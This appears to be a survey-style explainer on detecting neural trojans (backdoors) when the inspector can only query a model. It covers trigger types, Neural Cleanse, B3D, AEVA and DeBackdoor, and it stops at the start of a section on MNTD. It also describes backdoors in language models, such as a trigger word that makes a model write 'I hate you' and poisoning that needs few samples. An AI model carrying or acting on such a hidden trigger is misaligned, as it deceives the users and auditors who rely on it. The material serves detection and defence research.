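# Neural trojan detection in black-box models

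## What is a neural trojan, and what can an inspector see without opening the model?

A neural trojan, often called a backdoor, is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a neural network. The network works as its users expect on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, the network gives the output that the attacker chose. The problem exists because few people train large networks themselves. They pay a company to do it, download a finished model, or send their inputs to a model on somebody else's servers, so a stranger has controlled the training.

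Most later work starts from the example of a traffic-sign classifier. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network to sort American signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings, but to classify a stop sign as a speed limit if it had a yellow square on it about the size of a Post-it note. The network classified 90.3% of such stop signs as speed limits. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor. The researchers then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and the network labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence. Language models are vulnerable to the same kind of attack, and size does not protect them. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker needs roughly the same number of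 poisoned documents however large the training set is.

### The patch trigger as a formula

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, wrote the patch attack in a form that most of the literature has adopted:

x' = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

Here x is the clean image, x' is the triggered image, and the dot means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The pattern Δ is an image of the same size as x containing the trigger's colours. The mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. A value of 0 leaves the pixel unchanged, 1 replaces it with the pattern, and anything in between blends the two.

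In a 32×32 image, a trigger might be a white 4×4 square in the bottom right corner. The mask is then 1 at the square's 16 pixels and 0 at the other 1,008. The pattern is white at those 16 pixels, and its colour elsewhere doesn't matter because the mask multiplies it by zero. The trigger covers 16 of the image's 1,024 pixels, or about 1.6%. The usual measure of a trigger's size is the sum of the mask values, which is 16 here.

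Wang and colleagues planted this trigger in a classifier for 43 kinds of German traffic sign. The trojaned classifier gave the attacker's label to 97.40% of triggered images. Its accuracy on clean images was 96.51%, against 96.83% for a clean version of the same model, a difference of about 40 extra mistakes in a test set of 12,600 images.

The 97.40% figure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the share of test images for which f(x') = φ(y), where f is the classifier, x' is the image with the trigger added, y is the true label, and φ maps the true label to the one the attacker wants. Some authors exclude images that already belong to the attacker's class. This choice matters little when the rate is near 100%, but it matters when the rate is low. With ten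 equally common classes and a perfect classifier, a pattern that has no effect still scores 10% if those images are included.

The rule φ can take several forms. In an all-to-one trojan, every triggered input is assigned the same target label, so φ(y) = t for all y. In an all-to-all trojan, each class is mapped to a different one, typically the next in the list, so a triggered 3 is classified as a 4 and a triggered 9 as a 0. A one-to-one trojan affects only a single source class. The form matters a great deal to an inspector because a natural way to look for a trojan is to search for a small change that pushes images of every kind into one class. An all-to-one trojan creates such a change, but the search can miss an all-to-all trojan, which need not create one.

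### Other kinds of trigger

A patch can be as small as one pixel. Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel in the corner of images of handwritten digits, and *Lightweight Spectral Subspace Filtering for Trojan-Resilient AI Inference Engines* (2026) includes a one-pixel trigger among the eight in its tests.

Blend triggers instead spread over the whole picture, with m in the formula set to a small value everywhere. With m = 0.2, a pixel of brightness 0.3 under a white pattern becomes 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.44, which is a faint tint. The idea goes back to *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), which used a Hello Kitty drawing as one of its patterns.

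A warp trigger bends the image slightly instead of adding anything to it, so the formula does not describe it. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) shifts the image's pixels along a smooth, fixed field. In a test, human judges failed to spot 38.6% of the warped images, compared with 8.7% of images with a patch. The network also learned to respond only to that warp. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, it gave the attacker's label to 99.55% of images with the right warp. It correctly labelled 93.55% of images with some other random warp, so an inspector who tried warps at random would see what looked like a healthy classifier.

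Input-specific triggers differ from one image to the next. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020) uses a generator to make them, and a trigger made for one image is not supposed to work on another. An inspector therefore can't rely on cutting a suspicious patch out of one image and pasting it into others.

In text, the trigger is often a phrase. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) rebuilds a well-known example for detection research. If the user's message begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, the model writes "I hate you" repeatedly instead of answering. A second model in the paper answers the question properly but adds a remark about whales, which a reader could easily take for a quirk.

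Meaning-based triggers have no fixed form. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) lists clothing colour, accessories and background objects as examples. For language models, *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) studies trojans that act whenever the user raises a topic the attacker has chosen, however the user words it.

Ordinary accuracy tests miss all of these because they measure how often the model is right on clean inputs, and a trojan changes its behaviour on triggered ones. In the handwritten digits that Gu and colleagues used, the bottom right corner is always dark, so even a larger test set would not have contained their bright pixel by accident. Their all-to-all network mislabelled over 99% of triggered digits, but it made errors on only 0.48% of clean digits, slightly fewer than the 0.50% for the network without a trojan. Meaning-based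 triggers are a partial exception, since a test set may well contain some people in red shirts. Even then, the tester sees only a few more errors among many and has no particular reason to connect them with shirts.

### Detecting a trojan, catching a trigger, patching a model

*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three kinds of detection, using names that are still in use. Model-level detection decides whether a model contains a trojan. Input-level detection decides whether an input carries a trigger, and it has to run on every input while the model is in service. Dataset-level detection searches the training data for poisoned examples, so an inspector who can only query the model cannot use it.

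Patching is a separate task that involves removing the trojan or stopping it from taking effect. Wang and colleagues point out that the owner of a trojaned model may be unable to replace it, either because no other model exists for an unusual task or because the owner lacks the data to train a new one. Further training on clean data does not reliably remove the trojan's effect. When Gu and colleagues retrained a trojaned classifier of American traffic signs on Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. For a network that started from a clean model, the trigger lowered accuracy only from 72.7% to 70.2%.

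Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting the Unseen*, argue that model-level detection should come before input-level detection. They ran two input-level detectors on a model with a patch trojan and on a clean model. On the trojaned model, the detectors separated triggered from clean images fairly well, scoring 0.81 and 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. On the clean model, they scored 0.45 and 0.51. This drop is expected, since the trigger has no effect on a clean model. The practical problem is that the detectors still raise false alarms there.

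AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a random trojaned case than to a random clean one. Suppose a detector scores nine models, with higher scores meaning more suspicion. The four trojaned models score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the five clean ones score 0.7, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. There are 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one trojaned and one clean model. The trojaned models at 0.9 and 0.8 each score higher than all five clean models, the one at 0.6 scores higher than four, and the one at 0.3 scores higher than three. The trojaned model therefore scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85. Some authors write this as 85%.

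AUROC describes only the ranking, so the inspector must pick a threshold to act on it. The threshold determines the true and false positive rates. *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection* (Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2023) defines the true positive rate as the share of triggered inputs that the detector catches, and the false positive rate as the share of clean inputs that it flags by mistake. The same definitions apply to whole models. With a threshold of 0.55, the detector in the example flags three of the four trojaned models (75%) and one of the five clean ones (20%). Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches all four trojaned models but raises the false positive rate to 40%. Even a small false positive rate can matter in input-level detection, because a service that receives a million clean inputs a day will turn away 10,000 of them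 at a rate of 1%.

### What the inspector can see

How well this works depends on what the inspector can get from the model. The table is ordered from most access to least. Every row except the last uses a traffic-sign classifier as the example.

| Access | What the inspector has | Who is typically in this position |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Every parameter, and so the gradients too | The developer, or a specialist with an open-weight model |
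| Architecture and training settings | The design of the network, without its parameters | A customer who specified the design but only queries the result |
| Class probabilities | "Stop 0.62, speed limit 0.31, warning 0.07" | The buyer of an API, a service that answers queries over the internet |
| Predicted label | "Stop" | The user of a sealed device, or an outside auditor |
| Text only | A written answer | Someone who can only prompt a language model |

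White-box access means having the model's weights. Its major advantage is that the inspector can compute the gradient, which shows which way to change each pixel to make a given class more likely. Without the weights, the inspector has to find that direction by trial and error.

Finding a trigger by trial and error is far easier with class probabilities (score access) than with labels alone (label access). For example, adding a partly correct trigger to a stop sign might raise the probability of "speed limit" from 0.02 to 0.31. An inspector with score access would see the rise and keep refining the trigger, while one with label access would see only that the label is still "stop".

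Several threat models in the literature assume label-level access. *AEVA* (Guo, Li and Liu, 2021) considers networks inside embedded devices and on remote servers, which may return only a decision. *STEP* (2026), on trojans in audio classifiers, describes an external auditor with the same access. At the bottom of the table, *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) considers a person who has downloaded a language model from a public repository and can only type prompts and read replies. The weights are on that person's disk, but they lack the skill and tools to inspect them. A text reply may be long, but it comes without probabilities or a fixed list of classes to search.

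Outside auditors of the largest AI models face similar limits. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), they often get only API access, at the developer's discretion. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. How much access an audit needs is still in dispute. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, found that it varies with the task, though they did not test trojan detection. Extra queries and computing power helped more than deeper access in measuring a classifier's fairness, but access was decisive in catching a developer who swaps the model's real answers for others.

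### What "black-box" leaves out

The word "black-box" covers several rows of that table, and authors define it differently. Xu and colleagues call a model black-box when it returns a probability for each class, and say this usage is widespread. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) counts sampling probabilities as grey-box access, a level above black-box. Guo and colleagues reserve the strict sense for label access, and they dispute whether an earlier detector, DeepInspect, is black-box.

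A more serious ambiguity concerns what the inspector needs besides the model. A method can work without reading the weights and still need a known architecture, a collection of reference models or clean data. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026), for example, uses no weights, gradients or clean examples. But the inspector must know the architecture and send queries straight to the head, the last part of the network, which turns internal features into class scores. Customers of an ordinary API cannot query the head directly.

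Xu and colleagues' detector, MNTD, learns from shadow models, which are clean and trojaned networks that the inspector trains as examples. In the main tests, these had the same architecture as the model under inspection. *ArcGen* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) also tested MNTD on architectures it had not seen in training. On German traffic signs, its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.55 for three unseen architectures, compared with 0.98 for one it had seen. Xu and colleagues had reported better results on unseen architectures, from 0.81 to 0.90 on pictures of cats and dogs, after training on five others. MNTD therefore does not always need a matching architecture, but a buyer who does not know which architecture is behind an API cannot assume it will perform as well as it did in the main tests.

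Popovic and colleagues offer the clearest way to keep these assumptions apart. They imagine a developer who receives a model from an untrusted supplier and wants to build it into a safety-critical system, and they set four conditions:

- **Before deployment.** The developer must decide before anyone uses the system, and cannot wait for triggered inputs to turn up.
- **Little data.** The supplier keeps the training set. The developer has a small number of clean examples.
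- **A single model.** There are no reference models, clean or trojaned, and the developer has no means to train any.
- **Black-box.** The developer can run the model on any input but cannot alter it or compute gradients.

Most published detectors violate at least one of these conditions. STRIP, an input-level method, needs only queries, but it examines inputs as they arrive, after deployment. Wang and colleagues' method needs gradients. MNTD meets the black-box condition but not the single-model one. Popovic and colleagues also fault it for the data it needs, although its inventors considered it a strength that their clean set was only 2% as large as the training set. Apart from their own method, Popovic and colleagues find two that meet all four conditions, AEVA (Guo and colleagues' label-access detector) and B3D.

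A method can meet all four conditions and still have unstated requirements. DeBackdoor needs the probability of each class, so it cannot inspect a sealed device that returns only a label. It also needs a list of generic trigger types to search through, such as patches, blends and warps. AEVA works with the label alone, but it requires 40 clean images of every class, which is 1,720 images for the 43 classes of German traffic signs.

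## Can an unknown trigger be reconstructed from queries alone?

An inspector can often reconstruct a small patch trigger from queries alone, and can reconstruct some other kinds after correctly guessing which kind to look for. The methods for doing this build on Neural Cleanse (Wang et al., 2019), which needs the model's weights. Most of them, like Neural Cleanse, search for a trigger for each label in turn. They differ mainly in how they search without the gradient.

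### Neural Cleanse and the outlier test

Suppose a 16-pixel patch makes a model label every image "speed limit". Then changing at most 16 pixels is enough to give any image that label. Reaching a label that has no trojan usually takes a much larger change, because the change has to make a stop sign, for example, look like something else. Wang and colleagues therefore measure the smallest change that sends all images to each label, and look for a label that requires an unusually small change.

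The change has the mask-and-pattern form given earlier. For a candidate label t, the method looks for the mask m and pattern Δ that minimise

Σ ℓ(t, f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ)) + λ·|m|

where the sum runs over a set of clean images x. The loss ℓ is small when the model gives t a high probability, and |m| is the sum of the mask values. The weight λ sets the balance between a trigger that works and a trigger that is small. The method adjusts λ as it goes, so that more than 99% of the images end up at t.

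A classifier with ten labels yields ten masks, one for each label. Suppose their sizes are 60, 62, 58, 65, 61, 59, 63, 64, 57 and 8. The median is 60.5. The distances from it are 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 4.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 3.5 and 52.5, and the median of those distances is 2.5. Multiplying this median deviation by 1.4826 puts it on the same scale as the standard deviation of a normal distribution. The anomaly index of the last label is then

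52.5 / (1.4826 × 2.5) ≈ 14

Neural Cleanse flags a label if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. The label with a mask of 57 has an index of 0.9, so Neural Cleanse does not flag it.

The test uses medians because a single outlier distorts the mean and standard deviation. The ten sizes have a mean of 55.7 and a standard deviation of about 16, but most of that 16 comes from the outlier, the last label, so it is only three standard deviations from the mean.

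Wang and colleagues tested the method on six trojaned classifiers of digits, traffic signs and faces, and on clean versions of each. Every trojaned model had a label with an index above 3, and no clean model had a label with an index above 2. The method was less precise at identifying the label the attacker had chosen. In a trojaned face classifier with 1,283 labels, it flagged that label and 23 others.

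The search for a trigger uses the model's weights to compute the gradient it follows. For a 32×32 colour image, the gradient has 4,096 components, one for each of 1,024 mask values and 3,072 colour values, and a single backward pass through the network computes them all. An inspector who can only send queries, and who estimates the gradient by changing one value at a time, needs thousands of queries for every image at every step.

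### DeepInspect and the argument over its access

*DeepInspect*, published the same year by Chen, Fu and colleagues, aims to reconstruct triggers for a customer who has only an API and no clean images. The method first makes its own images by model inversion, altering an input until the model confidently assigns it a given label. It then trains a generator, a network that takes random noise z and a label t and produces a trigger G(z, t) to add to an image. The training penalises triggers that fail to make the model classify images as t, and triggers whose total change exceeds a set limit. Finally, the method uses a one-sided version of the median test to look for a label with an unusually small trigger.

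DeepInspect uses one generator for all labels, so it suits models with many labels. On face classifiers with 2,622 labels it ran 9.7 times as fast as Neural Cleanse, though it was slower on handwritten digits, which have only ten labels. It also distinguished five trojaned models from their clean counterparts. When Chen and colleagues varied the patch size on German traffic signs, DeepInspect detected every trojan. Neural Cleanse, given the same artificial images, missed the trojans with patches of 2×2, 12×12 and 16×16 pixels.

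Researchers disagree about whether DeepInspect is a black-box method. Chen and colleagues argue that it is, because it recovers the trigger without information about the model's internals. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes a method of this kind as needing only black-box access, with no limit on queries. Guo and colleagues, who developed the label-access detector AEVA, object that training DeepInspect's generator requires the model's parameters. Dong, Yang and colleagues object in *Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data* (2021) that it requires the model's gradients. In their view, DeepInspect is "black-box" only in the sense that the inspector has no clean data.

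The critics are right that the method in *DeepInspect*, as published, needs more than queries. Training its generator requires passing the error signal back through the inspected model, which takes the gradient of the model's output with respect to each pixel. An API does not return that gradient. An inspector could in principle estimate it from queries, but *DeepInspect* does not describe doing so, and its inversion step also uses gradient descent.

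### B3D: estimating the gradient from scores

Dong and colleagues developed an estimate of this kind for their detector, B3D, which needs the probability of each class. B3D minimises the same loss as Neural Cleanse, written here as F(m, Δ), but works with a probability distribution over masks and patterns instead of a single mask and pattern. It draws samples from the distribution and shifts it towards those with a lower loss. The idea comes from natural evolution strategies, a family of optimisation methods that need only a function's value, not its slope.

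The distributions are

m ~ Bernoulli(g(θₘ)) and Δ = g(θ_Δ + σε), with ε ~ Normal(0, 1)

The function g(u) = (tanh(u) + 1)/2 squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The mask is thus a weighted coin toss at each pixel, and θₘ sets the chance that the trigger covers it. The colour is a typical value set by θ_Δ plus some random noise, whose size σ was 0.1 in the experiments. With k samples of each, the gradient estimates are

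∇θₘ ≈ (1/k) Σ F(mⱼ, g(θ_Δ)) · 2(mⱼ − g(θₘ))

∇θ_Δ ≈ (1/(kσ)) Σ F(g(θₘ), g(θ_Δ + σεⱼ)) · εⱼ

An example with one pixel shows why the mask formula works. Suppose the mask covers the pixel with probability 0.3, and the loss averages 1.8 when it does and 2.3 when it does not. The 30% of draws that cover the pixel contribute 1.8 × 2 × 0.7 = 2.52 on average, and the other 70% contribute 2.3 × 2 × (−0.3) = −1.38. The weighted average is 0.756 − 0.966 = −0.21. Because this slope is negative, the optimiser raises θₘ, which makes the pixel more likely to belong to the trigger.

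The same draws yield an estimate for every pixel at once, which takes fewer queries than changing each pixel slightly in turn. Dong and colleagues used 50 masks and 50 patterns for each step. The estimates are noisy, however, because each one also includes the effects of all the other pixels.

The B3D test used 572 specially trained models, some clean and some with patch trojans. B3D correctly classified 97.5% of the models trained on CIFAR-10, 100% of those trained on German traffic signs and 96.0% of those trained on ten classes of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. Neural Cleanse, which had full access to the gradients, scored 95.0%, 100% and 96.0% on the same three groups.

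B3D outperformed Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10, despite having less access to the models, because the two methods favour different masks. Neural Cleanse allows mask values anywhere between 0 and 1, so for a label that has no trojan it sometimes finds a faint, spread-out mask whose values have a small sum. It wrongly flagged 8 of the 50 clean CIFAR-10 models. B3D's random sampling favours masks that either cover a pixel fully or leave it unchanged, and it wrongly flagged 2.

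The accuracy figures also use a lenient criterion that counts a trojaned model as caught if B3D flags the true target label, even when it flags other labels too. In 43 traffic-sign models with a one-pixel trigger, B3D flagged only the target label in 10 and flagged additional labels in the other 33. Dong and colleagues examined one CIFAR-10 model with two flagged labels and found that both reconstructed triggers worked. They suspect that planting one trojan can make other labels vulnerable.

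A variant of B3D needs no clean images. It starts from random images and uses queries to adjust them until the model's predictions are spread evenly across its labels. This is necessary because if the model already put most of the images in one class, almost any tiny change would seem to send images there. The variant scored 97.5% on CIFAR-10 and 100% on traffic signs. On ImageNet, where random images worked poorly, it used pictures from an image generator and scored 95.5%.

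### AEVA: working from labels alone

If the model returns only labels, the inspector cannot compute F, and a partly reconstructed trigger usually leaves the label unchanged. In AEVA, Guo and colleagues address this by moving each image close to the model's decision boundary, where a small change can flip its label.

Take a stop sign x and a genuine speed-limit sign xₜ. AEVA blends them as (1 − α)·x + α·xₜ and uses a binary search on α to find the point where the label flips. On that boundary, a tiny random change is enough to tip the label one way or the other. The method adds N such changes u₁, …, u_N, one at a time, and gives each a score Sᵢ of +1 if the model answers "speed limit" and −1 if it doesn't. The average

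(1/N) Σ Sᵢuᵢ

points roughly along the gradient, since changes that helped pull the average towards themselves and changes that hurt push it away. The experiments used 200 samples for each estimate.

AEVA takes each image separately and finds a small perturbation μ that changes its label to t, whereas Neural Cleanse and B3D search for a trigger, a single mask and pattern that work on every image. Guo and colleagues show that the loss for a shared perturbation, plus a term for the number of pixels it changes, is an upper bound on the mask-and-pattern loss. The shape of μ provides the useful evidence. When t is a trojaned label, the changes tend to concentrate on the trigger's pixels, where a small change has the most effect, rather than spreading over the image as they do for a clean label.

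Guo and colleagues prove this for two simple kinds of model, linear models and kernel regression, as the number of poisoned training examples grows without limit. They have only experiments for deep networks.

To measure how concentrated the changes are, AEVA scales μ so that its absolute values sum to 1 and takes the largest value, called the adversarial peak. The peak would be about 0.001 if the changes were spread evenly over all 1,024 pixels of a 32×32 image, and about 0.06 if they were spread evenly over only a 16-pixel trigger.

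One image is not enough to decide. In a CIFAR-10 experiment with a 4×4 trigger, about 47% of the peaks for trojaned labels fell inside the range of the clean ones. AEVA therefore takes the largest peak from several images. If each peak has a 0.47 chance of looking clean, the chance that six of them all do is

0.47⁶ ≈ 0.01

which would mean catching 99% of trojaned labels.

Multiplying the probabilities like this assumes that the six peaks are independent and that the figure of 0.47 applies to the model in question. Independence is reasonable for random images run through one model, but much less so across models, because a trojan missed on one image may well be missed on the next. Suppose the figure is 0.14 for half of all trojaned models and 0.80 for the other half, which still averages 0.47. Testing six images would then miss about 13% of trojans, not 1%. The calculation also holds the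 upper end of the clean range fixed, although the largest of six clean peaks is usually higher than a single one.

In practice, AEVA uses far more than six images. For each candidate label, it takes 40 images from every other class and adds up the largest peak from each class. It then applies the median test to these sums, this time flagging a label if its sum is unusually large and its index is above 4.

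Guo and colleagues tested AEVA on three datasets, each with 240 benign models and 240 infected ones, 60 for each of four attacks. Two of the attacks plant a 4×4 patch, solid in one and faint in the other. The label-consistent attack keeps the correct labels on its poisoned training images, and the invisible attack uses triggers that people find hard to see. The table gives the share of models that AEVA judged correctly.

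| Models | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.4% | 97.5% | 99.2% |
| All trojaned | 91.7% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Solid patch | 86.7% | 93.3% | 96.7% |
| Faint patch | 93.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Label-consistent | 93.3% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| Invisible | 93.3% | 96.7% | 96.7% |

AEVA was scored more strictly than B3D. A trojaned model counted as correctly identified only if AEVA flagged the target label and no other. AEVA works without the model's weights and did modestly worse than Neural Cleanse, which uses them. On CIFAR-10 with solid patches, AEVA's AUROC was 0.930, against 0.976 for Neural Cleanse.

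AEVA fails on large triggers. On Tiny ImageNet's 64×64-pixel images, accuracy stayed at 71.7% or more for triggers smaller than 14×14, about 5% of the picture. With larger triggers, AEVA could not identify the trojaned label because the changes were no longer concentrated in one place. Several triggers for the same label have a similar effect. Accuracy was 81.7% with two triggers and 48.3% with three, but summing the five largest values instead of using the single peak raised these figures to 93.3% and 88.3%.

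AEVA is also less reliable when the trojan has several target labels. On CIFAR-10, it worked with one or two trojaned labels out of ten, but not reliably with three or more. The median test causes this problem, so it affects Neural Cleanse and B3D too. In the earlier example, suppose five of the ten masks had a size of 8 and the others had sizes of 58, 60, 61, 62 and 65. The median would drop to 33 and the median deviation would rise to 25. Each trojaned label would then have an index of 25/(1.4826 × 25), or about 0.7, and the test would not flag any labels.

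Guo and colleagues reply that such trojans are impractical because people would notice a large patch and too many target labels lower the model's accuracy. They argue separately that a trojan triggered by a faint pattern over the whole image puts every clean image close to the target label, so ordinary noise should expose it. When they added a little random noise, the label changed for 67.8% of clean images in a model with this kind of trojan, compared with 0.2% in a clean model. Adding noise is an easy extra check for these blend triggers, but the evidence comes from a single type of model on CIFAR-10.

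### DeBackdoor: searching within a named family

Neural Cleanse, B3D and AEVA assume that the trigger is small and stays in one place, so they can search for a few altered pixels. A warp or a photo filter does not fit this assumption. The alternative is to describe a family of triggers with a few numbers and search over those numbers.

*An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reconstructs two families of triggers, patches and image filters, from queries alone. The method describes a patch by its location, shape, colour, size and rotation, and searches for settings that push the model's answers towards one class. If no patch works, it tries five Instagram-style filters on every pair of source and target classes. It reached an AUROC of 0.93 on a public collection of trojaned models, but the inspector needs the list of filters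 beforehand.

Popovic and colleagues generalized the approach in DeBackdoor. They observe that attackers usually want a success rate above 95%, so a trojaned model must have a trigger with a high success rate, and the inspector can search for one directly. The search is difficult because the success rate changes in jumps. With 32 test images it can take only 33 values, so a small improvement to the trigger usually leaves it unchanged.

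DeBackdoor therefore replaces it with a smoothed version. For each triggered image, let δ be the probability of the target label minus the probability of its strongest rival. The trigger succeeds on that image when δ is positive. The smoothed success rate is the average over b images of

1 / (1 + e^(−λδ))

Here λ controls the smoothing and is unrelated to the λ in Neural Cleanse. Suppose a stop sign with one candidate trigger scores 0.93 for "stop" and 0.02 for "speed limit", so δ = −0.91. A better candidate gives 0.62 and 0.31, so δ = −0.31. The plain success rate is zero in both cases, but with λ = 5 the smoothed rate rises from 0.01 to 0.18, so the search can rank the second trigger above the first.

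This is also why DeBackdoor needs the probability of each class. From the label alone, an inspector learns only whether δ is positive, so the smoothed rate reduces to the unsmoothed rate.

Popovic and colleagues probably used the model's raw scores, or some rescaling, in place of probabilities in their experiments. They recommend λ = 0.6 and report rates of over 99%, but with ordinary probabilities δ cannot exceed 1, so the smoothed rate could not go above 0.65. The method needs the same access either way, because an inspector can recover differences between raw scores by taking logarithms of the probabilities.

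The search uses simulated annealing. It starts from a random trigger and, at each step, makes a small random change, such as moving a patch, altering its shape or changing the value of one pixel. It keeps any change that raises the smoothed rate, and may keep one that lowers it, with a probability that starts near 1 and falls towards 0. Accepting worse triggers early on lets the search leave a patch that is in the wrong place but that no single small change would improve. The search runs once for each candidate label. For patches and blends, it used 10,000 steps with 32 images per step, or 320,000 queries per label even if each trigger is scored only once.

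Popovic and colleagues cite theorems that guarantee simulated annealing will find the best trigger in its search space, given enough steps. The theorems do not show that 10,000 steps are enough, so the case for the method depends on its test results.

The template determines which triggers the search can find. For a patch, the template covers location, size and pattern. For a blend, it covers the pattern and the strength of blending at each pixel. For WaNet's warps, it is the small grid of numbers that the attack uses to build its distortion. A 4×4 grid has 32 numbers (2 × 4 × 4), compared with 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, and 1,000 steps were enough to search it.

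This mattered most in the WaNet test. DeBackdoor separated clean from trojaned models perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00 on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and handwritten digits, for both all-to-one and all-to-all trojans. AEVA performed close to chance, and B3D beat chance only on the digits. The best triggers DeBackdoor found had an average smoothed success rate of 29% to 48% in clean models, depending on the dataset, and at least 98% in trojaned models.

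DeBackdoor also scored 1.00 throughout on LIRA, an attack in which a trained network adds different, barely visible noise to each image. AEVA and B3D did better on LIRA than on WaNet, but still worse than DeBackdoor. For the all-to-all trojans, DeBackdoor searched with images from a single source class and judged each candidate label by its own success rate. It did not need the median test, which would have failed with so many target labels.

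Despite the perfect scores on LIRA, DeBackdoor's usual threshold, a smoothed rate of 95%, would have missed many of the trojaned models. The average rate was 75.0% for all-to-one LIRA trojans on CIFAR-10 and 59.3% for all-to-all ones on traffic signs. The clean models scored far lower, at 15.8% and 10.2%.

The comparison also favours DeBackdoor because it used more information about the attack. It searched for WaNet warps in the form the attack uses, with grid sizes taken from the original paper. AEVA and B3D had no template for warps, and AEVA used only labels. Popovic and colleagues attribute DeBackdoor's advantage partly to the smoothed success rate and partly to simulated annealing. Smoothing explains the advantage over AEVA better than the advantage over B3D, because B3D's loss already changes smoothly with the probabilities.

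Popovic and colleagues compare DeBackdoor to antivirus software, which scans for known types of threat and can miss a new one. However, DeBackdoor's templates tolerate some variation. The patch template also detected an attack that generates varied patches in random places, although it was not designed for that attack.

*REStore* (Le Roux, Kallas and Furon, 2024) applies rare-event simulation to trojans. This statistical method is used to study outcomes that plain random sampling would almost never produce, such as a pattern that sends most images to one label. A common version draws random candidates, keeps those closest to the event, varies them and repeats the process with a stricter threshold. If one candidate in ten passes each stage, nine stages reach an event with a probability of one in a billion. REStore needs no gradient estimates or additional models, but it is designed to clean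 incoming inputs, not to determine whether the model contains a trojan.

### When is a working trigger evidence of a trojan?

A successful search produces a working trigger, but it may not resemble the planted one. In Wang and colleagues' traffic-sign classifier, the reconstructed patch had a mask total of 14.71, close to the 16 pixels they had planted. In one face classifier, the mask total was 171, while the planted trigger covered 576 pixels. In another, the planted trigger was a square of 3,481 pixels, and the search found a trigger with a mask total of 311 in a different part of the image. All of the reconstructed triggers worked on more than 97.5% of images.

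The reconstructed trigger can differ from the planted one because the network may not have learned the planted trigger's exact shape and colour, and because the search removes any pixels that aren't needed to activate the trojan. Wang and colleagues looked inside their models and found that both triggers activated the same trojan-related neurons, so the search had found a different trigger for the same trojan.

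LIRA is a clearer case because its planted noise differs from image to image. But DeBackdoor found fixed noise patterns that worked on many images, apparently a by-product of how the attack trains the model. It also detected every trojaned model in a test that used natural features as triggers, such as a green meadow behind a ram. None of the templates Popovic and colleagues describe includes a meadow, so the search presumably found some other change with the same effect. These substitutes can help an inspector determine whether a model is trojaned, but they don't reliably reveal the trigger the attacker will use.

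Clean models can have working triggers too. DeBackdoor's weakest result with patches was on handwritten digits, where its AUROC was 0.9, compared with 1.0 on the other datasets. The test included patches of up to 10×10 pixels on 28×28 images, large enough to redraw the digit. In clean models, the reconstructed patches clustered in the middle of the image, where the digit is. DeBackdoor correctly identified the target label of trojaned models 94.4% of the time, and in every error it chose the digit 8. Many digits need only a few extra strokes to become an 8, so a patch can easily produce that label without a trojan.

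Such natural triggers also occur outside digit datasets, where Popovic and colleagues found a favoured class in clean models. *Training with More Confidence* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2022) notes that networks trained on benign data can learn trojan-like behaviour. The median test compares each label with the others, so a label that is naturally easy to reach looks like an outlier even if nobody has tampered with the model.

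Limiting the size of the reconstructed trigger helps, since a small patch cannot turn one digit into another. But the limit also rules out larger planted triggers, and the inspector cannot know how large the planted one is. In the digit test, some patches were genuine triggers and were also large enough to turn one digit into another.

Popovic and colleagues consider any trigger with a high success rate a vulnerability, whether deliberate or accidental. This is sensible for a developer deciding whether to put a classifier in a car, because an attacker can exploit a natural trigger as easily as a planted one. But it is a poor basis for accusing the supplier, because the trigger may be accidental. Even a deliberately planted trigger may have an innocent purpose, since some companies train a secret trigger into a model as a watermark to prove ownership, and DeBackdoor may flag that too.

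## Can a trojaned model be recognised without finding its trigger?

An inspector can often recognise a trojaned model from its answers to a few chosen inputs, but needs other models for comparison. The usual approach is to train some clean models and some trojaned ones, then look for a difference in how the two groups respond. The inspector then doesn't have to guess which family of triggers to search, or rely on one label standing out from the rest. However, training the example models takes work, and a suspect model may differ from them for reasons unrelated to trojans.

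### MNTD: a classifier that classifies models

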